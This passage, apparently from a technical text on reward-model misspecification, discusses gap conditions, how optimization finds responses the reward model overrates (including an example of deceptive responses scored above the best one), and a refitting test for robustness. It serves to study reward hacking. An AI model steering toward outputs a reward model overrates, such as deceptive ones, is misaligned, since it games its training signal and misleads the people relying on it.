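The gap condition fits language poorly. Changing a comma in the best response usually produces another that is almost as good, so Δ is close to zero over the set of all responses. The gap may be substantial among ten clearly different candidates, and people can measure it by comparing them directly, but that comparison also identifies the best candidate, so they no longer need the reward model to choose.

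Gap-adjusted misspecification requires the model to be most accurate on the best responses, whereas optimization tends to find responses that the model overrates. In the earlier example, the model overrated each deceptive response by 1, but these responses were only 0.9 worse than the best one, so ρ would have to be above 1. One such response is enough to show that the fitted reward model violates the condition. However, the theorem requires only that some function in the same class satisfies the condition, and another function might.

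A developer can test a reward model's robustness by refitting it on differently weighted mixtures of the same comparisons. If the top-ranked response to a prompt changes, at least one fit ranks a worse response first, unless the responses are equally good. If it never changes, all the fits may still be wrong in the same way. For example, when two actions have features 3 and 1 and rewards 18 and 20, the fitted weight on the feature is positive for every mixture, so the worse action always ranks first.
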